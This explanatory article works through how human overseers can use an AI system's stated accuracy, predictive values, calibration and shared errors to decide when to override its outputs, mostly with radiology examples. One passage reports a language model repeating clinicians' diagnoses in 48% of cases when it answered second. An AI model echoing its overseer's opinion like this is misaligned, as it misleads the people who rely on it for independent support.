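# How overseers should use a model's stated accuracy rate when deciding to override it

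## What a stated accuracy rate says about a single output

An AI system's stated accuracy is the share of its outputs that were correct in some set of past cases, as reported to its users. For instance, a hospital may tell its radiologists that a scan-reading program is right 90% of the time. An overseer is a person who sees the AI's output and has the authority to accept or replace it. An override is a final decision by the overseer that differs from the AI's output. It is corrective if the AI was wrong and harmful if the AI was right.

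Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to state the level of accuracy, and the circumstances that may affect it, in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 13*). The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Neither article includes a rule for how overseers should use the stated accuracy when deciding whether to override an output.

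A radiologist is working through a list of head CT scans. Software has flagged one scan for a suspected brain bleed, but she sees no bleed. The hospital has told her that the software is 90% accurate. Even if that figure is correct, the chance that a flag is right can be closer to one in three when bleeds are uncommon among the scans she reads, so she can't treat 90% as the chance that she has missed a bleed.

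### Where the figure comes from

Developers often measure a model's accuracy rate on a test set, a collection of past cases with known answers. CuraCloud did this for CuraRad-ICH, a program that flags suspected brain bleeds so that radiologists can read those scans first. Its 2020 summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Innolitics reproduces online, describes 388 stored scans from 296 imaging facilities, 213 with a bleed and 175 without. The program flagged 90.6% of the bleeds and cleared 93.1% of the other scans, so it was correct on about 92% overall. More than half of these scans contained a bleed, whereas CuraCloud used estimates of between 1% and 15% for ordinary clinical work.

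A hospital can also audit the system locally by running it on its own archive. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, scored 114,229 past screening mammograms from a single institution with Mirai, an open-source cancer-risk model whose developers had used none of that institution's data. The advantage of such an audit is that it uses the local mix of cases. In this archive, 0.76% of the mammograms came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within a year.

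For general-purpose language models, the stated accuracy rate usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. The rate measures accuracy on those questions, which may be very different from the cases the overseer reviews.

Finally, the model itself can state how likely it is to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then give a probability of success for each. Unlike figures from the other three sources, these probabilities are not based on a count of right answers. There are reasons to discount all four sources somewhat, but the problem with the radiologist's 90% arises even if we take the figure at face value.

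### One accuracy figure, two override decisions

Suppose the software reads 1,000 scans and 50 of them contain a bleed. The prevalence, or share of cases with the condition, is then 5%. Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the software flags, and specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it clears. Suppose both are 90%. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* defines accuracy as the number of true results divided by all observations, so accuracy is also 90%.

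| | Bleed | No bleed | All scans | Share right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 45 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 140 | 32.1% (positive predictive value) | 67.9% (false discovery rate) |
| Software clears the scan | 5 (misses) | 855 (correct all-clears) | 860 | 99.4% (negative predictive value) | 0.6% (false omission rate) |
| All scans | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 90% (accuracy) | 10% |
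| Share the software gets right | 90% (sensitivity) | 90% (specificity) | 90% (accuracy) | | |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns of the table, which group patients by their true condition. The radiologist doesn't know the true condition. She has the model's output, so she needs the rates calculated from the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that are right. The false discovery rate and the false omission rate are the shares of flags and all-clears, respectively, that are wrong.

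Her scan is one of the 140 flags, of which 45 are right. A colleague suspects a bleed on a scan that the software has cleared. That scan is one of 860 all-clears, of which 855 are right. Both radiologists disagree with software they have heard is "90% accurate", but its flags are wrong two times in three and its all-clears only about once in 170.

Overriding every flag would correct 95 outputs and make 45 wrong, while overriding every all-clear would correct 5 and make 855 wrong. Overriding every flag would raise the accuracy of the final decisions from 90% to 95%, because all 950 bleed-free scans would come out right, but it would miss every bleed. A predictive value of 32% is therefore not enough reason to override a flag. The radiologist also has to consider what she sees on the scan and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

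The predictive values follow from three numbers. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $P$, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give them as

$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot P}{Se \cdot P + (1-Sp)(1-P)}, \qquad NPV = \frac{Sp\,(1-P)}{(1-Se)\,P + Sp\,(1-P)}$$

while accuracy is $Se \cdot P + Sp\,(1-P)$. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, as in the table, prevalence drops out of the accuracy formula altogether. The software is 90% accurate in a clinic where half the scans show a bleed, and 90% accurate where one in a hundred does. Its flags are right 90% of the time in the first clinic and 8% of the time in the second. Only at a prevalence of one half does the headline figure describe a flag and an all-clear equally well.

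CuraRad-ICH shows the same slide. At a prevalence of 15%, CuraCloud calculated, 70% of its flags would be right, and at 1% only 11.8%. (For the test set itself the summary prints a positive predictive value of 89.1% and a negative one of 91.8%. The scan counts give about 94% and 89%. The printed figures match the negative predictive value and the overall accuracy, so someone has probably put them in the wrong places.)

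A low accuracy figure can mislead too. The arithmetic in Monaghan and colleagues' example, a blood-and-ultrasound measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men, also applies to AI. At the cutoff they discuss, the test gives 489 true positives, 1,400 false positives, 10 missed cancers and 263 correct all-clears. Its accuracy is only 35%, but 96% of its all-clears are right, in a group where 77% of the men had no significant cancer. A stricter cutoff raises accuracy to about 60%, but it also raises the number of missed cancers to about 140 and lowers the share of all-clears that are right to about 87%. Many AI systems also produce a score that someone has to divide into "flag" and "clear", and a stated accuracy applies only to the cutoff used to measure it.

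*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes predictive values as the statistics that patients and clinicians find most useful, but warns that they don't transfer between populations with different prevalence. A predictive value reported without the prevalence behind it is therefore of little use to an overseer. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) suggests that labels could include sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. It also recommends confidence intervals for every estimate and separate results for different cutoffs. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finalising this guidance a priority for its 2027 fiscal year.

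### Accepting too much and accepting too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) draws on the research literature to define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI outputs and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Reliance here refers to what overseers do, whether or not they trust the model. For example, a radiologist with a long list of cases may distrust the software and still accept its output to save time.

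To tell whether the AI changed someone's mind, researchers need the person's answer from before the AI's output appeared. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these first answers to sort the cases where exactly one party was right. If the person was right, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching to the AI's is over-reliance. If the AI was right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first answer is a form of under-reliance. This definition of over-reliance is narrower than the one above because it leaves out an overseer who independently makes the same mistake as the AI and so accepts a wrong output without switching. The radiologist with the flagged scan will fall into one of the four groups, but she can't know which until a later scan or the patient's course shows whether the flag was correct.

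Defining over-reliance by outcome mixes poor judgement with bad luck. If a radiologist accepts all 860 all-clears in the table, the five that missed a bleed count as over-reliance, even though accepting each one was sensible unless the scan showed signs of the bleed. When reading any count of wrong acceptances, it therefore helps to ask whether the overseer could have told the wrong outputs from the correct ones.

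### Overall rates, domain-level rates and item-level confidence

Reporting reliability for narrower sets of cases can help tell them apart. The 90% is an overall rate, averaged over the whole test set, while a domain-level rate covers one type of case, task or population. Suppose the software is right on 95% of ordinary scans and 70% of scans taken after brain surgery, and one scan in five is post-surgery. The overall rate is still 90%, but the 70% is much more useful to a radiologist reading a post-surgery scan. FDA's draft recommends breakdowns by patient characteristics, site and equipment, and the EU's Article 13 calls for performance on specific groups "when appropriate". CuraCloud reported its program's sensitivity separately for thin and thick image slices (92.2% and 89.1%, not a significant difference). A domain-level accuracy rate still combines flags and all-clears, so the problem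 in the table remains within each smaller set of cases.

Item-level confidence is the probability a system assigns to one output being correct, such as 55% for a particular flag. Its usefulness depends first on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a system is calibrated, 80% of the outputs it rates at 80% are correct. ChatGPT was poorly calibrated on the geometry problems discussed earlier. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, but Khaitan and colleagues put its actual success rate at 0.103.

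Calibration alone isn't enough, however. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system which attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has no calibration error, even though its right and wrong answers receive identical scores. In the 1,000 scans, that system would print "90%" on all of them, and 900 outputs would be right. A second system could print 32.1% on each flag and 99.4% on each all-clear. It would be just as well calibrated, with the same average, and far more useful to someone deciding what to override. Only the second system has discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

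The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first system scores 0.090 and the second 0.036, although their outputs are the same. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to compare the confidence that 15 frontier language models state in words, and treats it as separate from accuracy. An overseer who knows only that one model is more accurate than another can't tell from that which model's stated confidence to believe.

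### What different kinds of evidence can show

Probability theory can establish how an overseer should use any of these figures, given the costs of the two errors and the strength of the overseer's own evidence, but not whether overseers actually use them that way.

Controlled experiments come closest to isolating how a stated accuracy rate affects behaviour, because researchers can tell one group 60% and another 90% and keep everything else the same. But they are less realistic: of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Records from hospitals and screening programmes cover real professionals and patients, but nobody assigned the stated accuracy at random, and researchers often learn the correct diagnosis for only some of the cases. For example, a patient whom both the software and the doctor cleared may never have another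 scan.

Forecasting is unusual in that questions resolve on a known date whether or not anyone agreed with the forecast, so researchers can compare stated probabilities and past track records with what happened. But forecasters are mostly combining estimates, which is less like the radiologist's yes-or-no choice. Mock-jury studies test whether laypeople adjust their verdicts when they hear an error rate for a piece of expert or machine evidence. These studies can show whether hearing the rate changes verdicts and in which direction, but usually not whether the verdicts are right, because an invented case usually has no true answer.

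## Theory: the Bayesian rule for overriding an output

A radiologist who sees no bleed on a scan the software has flagged must weigh the software's opinion against her own. How much weight each deserves depends on how often each is right, how common bleeds are, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and whether she and the software tend to make mistakes on the same scans. It is easiest to derive the rule from the two accuracy rates alone, then add the other factors one at a time.

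### When two answers conflict

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely before anyone looks. The AI is right with probability $a$. The overseer forms her own answer before she sees the AI's, and on a case like this one she is right with probability $c$. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. When their errors are independent, the AI is the one with probability proportional to $a(1-c)$, and the overseer with probability proportional to $(1-a)c$. The odds that the AI is right after a disagreement are therefore

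$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{1-c}{c}$$

An AI with 90% accuracy starts with odds of 9 to 1 of being right. If the overseer is right 70% of the time, her disagreement multiplies those odds by 3/7, which lowers the AI's chance of being right from 90% to 79%. That is not enough to justify overriding it. If she is right 95% of the time, the AI is right in only 32% of their disagreements. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should override only if her chance of being right, $c$, exceeds the AI's accuracy, $a$. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the same cutoff for workers choosing among any number of categories, who should adopt the AI's answer whenever their own calibrated confidence is below its accuracy.

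In this rule, $c$ must be a measured hit rate. A radiologist who feels 95% sure can't enter 0.95 unless she was right in 95% of past cases where she felt that sure. If she was right in only 80% of them, the AI is right in 69% of the disagreements, and her overrides do more harm than good. Measuring $c$ requires a record of the answers she gave before seeing the AI's, matched with the eventual diagnoses.

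Even a well-measured $c$ misleads if it comes from different cases than $a$. Suppose the radiologist's 95% holds for scans she finds easy. The software may get 99% of those scans right, but only 90% overall because it does worse on harder ones. The formula favours an override if we use 0.95 and 0.90, but using 0.95 and 0.99, the two rates for the easy scans, shows that she is right in only 16% of the disagreements on them.

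Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. For any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, there are situations where the rule does worse than the less accurate party, unless it always follows the same party (except perhaps when the other is completely certain). This can happen because a person's probabilities can be calibrated over all their cases but badly off over the cases where the AI disagrees. The result covers the worst case and doesn't show how often such situations occur. An overseer can avoid the problem by using past cases that record both answers and the truth, or by relying on independence if they can count on it.

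When a model attaches a confidence to each output, the overseer can compare its accuracy with their own at each confidence level rather than only overall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a switch-point, the level of model confidence at which the model and the human are equally accurate. The human should go with the model above that level. If the model is more accurate than the human at every level, the human should go with it regardless of its confidence.

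With more than two possible answers, the AI and the overseer can disagree and both be wrong. If an AI with 90% accuracy and an overseer with 70% accuracy never chose the same wrong answer, the AI would be right in 73% of disagreements, the overseer in 19% and neither in 8%. Comparing $c$ with $a$ still determines whom to follow, but the 8% chance that both are wrong is a reason to consider a third answer.

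### Prevalence and unequal costs

The two answers are not equally likely, because bleeds are much rarer than clear scans. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 scans contained a bleed and the software had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If the radiologist has 70% for both, and her errors are independent of the software's among the bleeds and among the bleed-free scans, she would disagree with the software on 340 scans. The software would be right on 79% of those, as the formula predicts. But it would be right on only 17% of the 80 scans that it flags and she would clear, compared with 98.7% of the 260 that it clears and she would call a bleed.

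It is therefore better to work with the odds of a bleed than with the odds that the AI is right. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a finding turns up in people with the condition than in people without it. The software's flag has a ratio of 9 (90% against 10%) and its all-clear a ratio of 1/9. If the radiologist's evidence is independent of the software's given the true condition, the ratios multiply:

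$$\text{odds of a bleed}=\frac{P}{1-P}\times LR_{\text{AI}}\times LR_{\text{overseer}}$$

where $P$ is the prevalence. She then has to decide how high the risk must be before she acts. Suppose a missed bleed costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. At a risk of $p$, acting has an expected cost of $1-p$ false alarms, and not acting has an expected cost of $50p$. The two are equal at $p=1/51$, just under 2%. Above that she should treat the scan as a bleed, whichever way the software went.

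After an all-clear from the software, the risk of a bleed is 0.6%, which is below the threshold. If she then sees evidence of a bleed with a likelihood ratio of 10, the risk rises to 5.5% and she should override, even though the all-clear is still 94% likely to be right. After a flag, the risk is 32%. If her own evidence points against a bleed with a ratio of 1/5, the risk falls to 8.7%. That is still above the threshold, so she shouldn't dismiss the flag even though it is probably wrong.

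With these costs, the radiologist with 70% sensitivity and specificity should never override. A cleared scan that she finds suspicious has only a 1.3% risk, and a flagged scan that she reads as clear still has a 17% risk. A radiologist with 95% for both should override all-clears but not flags, because a flagged scan that she reads as clear still has a 2.4% risk. If she went by $c>a$ alone, she would override both.

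These decisions are quite sensitive to how much worse one mistake is than the other. If the ratio is 10 to 1 instead of 50 to 1, the threshold is 9%, and the decisions about the 5.5% scan and the 8.7% scan both reverse. No accuracy figure can supply that ratio, so somebody has to judge how bad each mistake is.

### Errors that the AI and the overseer share

Independence fails when the same cases are hard for both the AI and the overseer. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

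Take accuracies of 90% and 70% again, with equal costs and equally likely answers. If errors are independent, both parties are wrong on 3% of cases, only the AI is right on 27% and only the overseer on 7%. Now suppose both are wrong on 8% of cases. Only the AI is right on 22% and only the overseer on 2%, so the AI is right in 92% of disagreements instead of 79%. If $s$ is the share of cases on which both are wrong,

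$$P(\text{AI right}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{1-c-s}{(1-c-s)+(1-a-s)}$$

Raising $s$ subtracts the same amount from both terms in the denominator, so it always favours the more accurate party and never changes which party that is. The rule "override only if $c$ exceeds $a$" therefore still holds when errors are shared, provided both rates describe the same cases. But shared errors do change the probability itself, which affects the decision when costs are unequal. They also make agreement less reassuring. An answer that both parties give is right 95% of the time with independent errors, but only 89% of the time with 8% shared errors, which is no better than the AI's answer alone.

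*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts that can be used to check the formula. It covers seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI. The last three columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Study | Clinicians right at first | AI right | AI right in disagreements, if errors were independent | AI right in disagreements, observed | AI wrong where clinicians kept a conflicting answer |
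|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 56% | 56% | 46% |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 62% | 68% | 41% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 48% | 48% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 73% | 83% | 65% | 68% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 55% | 57% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 46% | 45% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 45% | 42% | 79% |

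The simple formula is more accurate than one might expect, coming within six or seven points of the real figure every time. Its largest error is on the ECGs, where both parties were wrong on 20% of readings, although only 12% would be expected if their errors were independent. In that case, as the algebra implies, the real figure favours the more accurate party more strongly than the formula does.

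The final column relates to a theorem in the same paper, which assumes that people override only outputs they disagreed with from the start. Under that assumption, the human and AI together can be more accurate than either alone only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overrides, and the human's first answer is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human switches to the AI's answer. In four of the studies, the overrides failed this test, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. In the other three, they passed, and the final decisions were more accurate than either the human's or the AI's alone.

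A hospital can measure shared errors on its own cases with the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose. Clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, the hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and reviewers score both diagnoses. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8%, only the model on 6%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71%. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate, but this test needs a very large sample. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

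In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often human raters and a model were wrong on the same questions. They used 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three human raters were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

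Raters who saw candidate answers from Sonnet before deciding were correct on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. The raters were not randomly assigned, so the help may not account for the whole gap. Still, it suggests that an overseer can't apply a value of $c$ measured without the AI to answers she gives after seeing its output. The overseer can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A chatbot's agreement with the overseer is therefore not independent support if it has already read her opinion.

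### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared errors often come from shared information, and a person who doesn't notice the overlap will count that information twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this for someone estimating an unknown quantity. The human and the AI each see part of a pool of cues, such as test results and bedside observations, and each reports an average of the cues it sees. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has.

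A Bayesian who knew the overlap would extract only what was new in the AI's report, so seeing it could never make her worse off on average. The human in the model knows how precise each source is but combines them as if they had no cues in common, a mistake called correlation neglect. Precision here means one divided by the variance of the error. With $\tau_0$ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ for that of the human's information, $\tau_A$ for that of the AI's and $T$ for the sum of all three, her expected squared error is

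$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+2\lambda\,\frac{\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

Her error would be $1/T$ if the sources were independent, and the bracket shows how much the overlap inflates it. Without the AI, her error would be $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$.

If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the human's, even a weak AI improves her decisions. If the overlap $\lambda$ is more than half, the AI makes her decisions worse unless its precision exceeds $(2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H)$. For example, when $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1 and the overlap is 0.67, an AI with a precision below 0.68 makes her decisions worse. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the human and AI together do better than either alone. Above 1.10, the AI does better without her. Once the overlap passes 0.75, the combination is not best at any level of AI precision.

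Amin and colleagues conclude that handing the decision to the AI eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The conclusion depends on the second condition, because in the same model a human who combined the reports correctly would always be worth keeping. They also argue that $\lambda$ stays roughly constant as models improve, as long as the models draw on the same pool of information, so a better AI is not automatically less redundant. But they give no measured overlap for a real task, and a weighted average of two estimates can vary continuously, unlike a choice to accept or override.

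*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) looks for rules that are certain to help when the exact relation between the human's and the AI's signals is unknown. Negatively correlated errors strengthen the case for using the AI's signal. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be more accurate, the human noisier, or both, to compensate.

For yes-or-no questions, correlation neglect probably causes the largest errors when the two parties agree. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%, where the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. If the AI also flagged half of the healthy people the doctor flagged, two flags would mean only about a 9% chance.

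### The AI's output as a shift in the overseer's threshold

So far the radiologist's opinion has mostly been a plain yes or no, but what she sees on a scan can be anything from faintly suspicious to unmistakable. Signal detection theory represents this as a continuous quantity of evidence, which tends to be higher when the condition is present. She says "bleed" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Her sensitivity in this theory, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a bleed, in standard deviations. (It is a different quantity from the sensitivity in the table.)

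Robinson and Sorkin extended the theory to automated aids in 1985 with their contingent criterion model, which Bartlett and McCarley (2017) set out in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. The aid gives its answer first, and the human then uses a lower criterion after a "yes" and a higher one after a "no". The AI's output doesn't replace her judgement in this model. It changes how much evidence she should demand. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best criterion, with costs included, as

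$$\beta_i=U\times\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the condition given output $i$, and $U$ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The criterion $\beta_i$ is a likelihood ratio, so the radiologist can compare her evidence with it directly. If prevalence is 5% and misses are 50 times as costly as false alarms, then before she sees any output, she should call a bleed if her evidence has a likelihood ratio above 0.38. The criterion drops to 0.04 after a flag and rises to 3.4 after an all-clear. The ratios of 1/5 and 10 in the earlier examples were both above the relevant criterion.

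The criterion after an all-clear is 81 times the criterion after a flag. This ratio depends only on the software's sensitivity and specificity, so the overseer can use the stated figures to work out how far apart the two criteria should be. Changes in prevalence or costs multiply both criteria by the same factor, and the overseer's own skill doesn't affect either one.

Under this model, a much weaker overseer can add little. With equally likely answers, equally bad errors and normally distributed evidence, an overseer who is right 70% of the time alone would reach 90.2% by combining her evidence perfectly with that of a 90% accurate AI. She would override about one output in 100, and about 60% of those overrides would be corrective. An overseer who is right 90% of the time alone would reach about 95% and override 8 outputs in 100. Meyer and Kuchar find the same pattern across many combinations,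 with the largest gain when human and aid are about equally good. They also find that when one is much better than the other, trusting the aid slightly too much or too little makes the pair less accurate than its better member.

Their calculation assumes that the two parties' information is uncorrelated given the truth, that an alert doesn't change how well the human reads the evidence, and that the human's losses match those of the system as a whole. The second assumption is doubtful. Meyer and Kuchar mention experimental data suggesting that people may examine a case more carefully after an alert. The overseer would then have one value of $c$ for flags and another for all-clears. In experiments, people generally shift their criterion in the right direction but by less than the model recommends. Bartlett and McCarley compared the performance of participants using a 93% reliable aid with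 seven models of how people might combine their judgement with the aid's. The participants performed closest to the two least efficient models.

### Checking further, and the cost of effort

An overseer can often also check further before deciding, as when the radiologist orders another scan. If the scan would settle the question, it is worth at most the expected loss from the better of her two immediate choices. In the example, that is the smaller of $50p$ and $1-p$, measured in false alarms, which comes to 0.91 for the doubtful flag with an 8.7% risk and 0.29 for an ordinary all-clear with a 0.6% risk. The value is highest at the 2% threshold. If she has time for only a few extra checks, she should check the cases closest to the threshold, which are not necessarily the ones where she disagrees most strongly with the software.

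Many checks, such as asking a second reader, don't settle the question because they have error rates of their own. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure on ten existing datasets covering over 41,000 human decisions. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. Across the datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

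A second opinion can work better than advice and still be less accurate than the AI alone. If two overseers who are each right 70% of the time both disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a 62% chance that the AI is right. If errors are independent, two people should override that AI only if each is right more than 75% of the time. For an AI that is right 77% of the time, the average in Berger and colleagues' data, the threshold is about 65%. Shared errors make the second opinion even less useful. When the AI and the first person disagreed and the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

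A second AI may be a worse check than a second person. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for humans and models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An overseer who sees two leading models agree should therefore give their agreement less weight, perhaps much less.

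Checking takes effort, as does forming an opinion in the first place. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add this to the decision. Let $r$ be the overseer's reward for a correct decision, $k$ her penalty for a wrong one and $e$ the cost to her of working out the case herself. She does best for herself by accepting the AI's answer whenever

$$a\ge c-\frac{e}{r+k}$$

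If working out the case takes effort equivalent to losing a twentieth of $r+k$, she will defer to a 90% AI unless she would be right more than 95% of the time. Deferring can therefore be rational even when she knows both accuracy rates and is more accurate than the AI. The formula applies before she has worked out the case. Once she has an answer, she has already made the effort, so the ordinary rule applies again.

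Whether such deference is a problem depends on whose losses are in the formula. If a miss is disastrous for the patient but only mildly unpleasant for the radiologist, $r+k$ is far too small for the patient. Holstein and colleagues show that a bonus of $e/c$ for correct independent answers removes the distortion. In their experiment with 180 people classifying blurred images, a bonus offered only where the AI had low confidence reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A flat bonus on every image led people to pursue the bonus in ways that lowered their accuracy.

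Employers can also lower the cutoff for overriding. In the model from *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers who expect a penalty for visibly relying on an AI that is 90% accurate keep some answers they should give up. If the penalty matters as much to them as ten percentage points of accuracy, they keep their own answer whenever their confidence is between 80% and 90%.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) separates the effort of checking an output from the effort of redoing the task if the check finds an error. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, a check takes one minute and catches every error, and the AI is right 90% of the time. Leaving aside the cost of running the AI, checking every output and redoing the wrong ones takes an average of two minutes per task. The saving disappears once a check takes nine minutes, which can happen when verifying an answer means repeating most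 of the work.

### Relying too much and choosing the wrong cases

An overseer can fall short of these rules by overriding too often, too rarely, or on the wrong outputs. In *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) separate how often people override from how well they choose which outputs to override, for yes-or-no decisions. Someone who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones can't expect to beat the AI. If she knows that the AI is wrong 10% of the time and so overrides a random tenth of its outputs, her expected accuracy is 82%. Anyone who overrides more than 20% of a 90% accurate AI's outputs will be less than 90% accurate, even if she catches every mistake, because her harmful overrides will outnumber the corrective ones.

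Raees and Papangelis's review quotes a common definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that counting the AI errors people accept mixes up failing to tell the difference with failing to act on it. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer. They then compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, AI output and first answer.

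Suppose, as an invented example, that an overseer and an AI disagree on 340 scans. The AI is right on 40 of the 100 post-surgical scans and 230 of the 240 ordinary ones. With no other information, the best policy is to override the AI on the post-surgical scans and accept its output on the rest, which gets 290 right (60 + 230). An overseer who always follows the AI gets 270 right. This overseer relies on the AI too much, and Guo and colleagues would call the 20 lost cases reliance loss. Another overseer also overrides 100 times but picks the scans at random. She relies on the AI the right amount but gets only about 211 right, and her shortfall of about 79 is discrimination loss.

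Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The participants relied on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so teaching them to trust it less would hardly have helped. The benchmark is somewhat generous because Guo and colleagues estimated it from the same data they used it to judge, but they confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

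In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy rate had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap explanation, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the rate helped people recognise where the AI had the advantage. But the rate was the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could have done this on its own.

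## Theory: how far to trust the stated rate and how finely to break it down

The rule for overriding compares the overseer's accuracy with the AI's, and so far we have treated the AI's accuracy as known. But the radiologist has only the vendor's figure of 90% and, after a few weeks, the correct diagnoses for 20 scans, 11 of which the software got right. She has to decide what accuracy to assume for the next scan.

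### Updating the stated rate with local results

A beta distribution can combine the two figures. It describes how plausible each possible accuracy rate is, and two numbers determine it: the stated accuracy $m$ and a weight $s$, the number of local cases that the stated figure is worth. If the software then gets $k$ of $n$ local cases right, the estimate of its accuracy becomes

$$\frac{s\,m+k}{s+n}$$

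If the published 90% is given the weight of 20 local cases, it counts as 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Adding 20 scans on which the software was right 11 times and wrong 9 times gives 29 right out of 40, or 72.5%. If the published rate is given the weight of 500 cases, the same 20 scans lower the estimate only to 88.7%. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a radiologist who is right 80% of the time should prefer her own answer under the lower weight and the software's under the higher one.

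It is tempting to set $s$ to the size of the test set. That is correct only if the hospital's scans resemble a random draw from the same pool. Otherwise $s$ depends on how much the accuracy of such software varies from site to site. If the standard deviation between sites is $\sigma$, then

$$s=\frac{m(1-m)}{\sigma^2}-1$$

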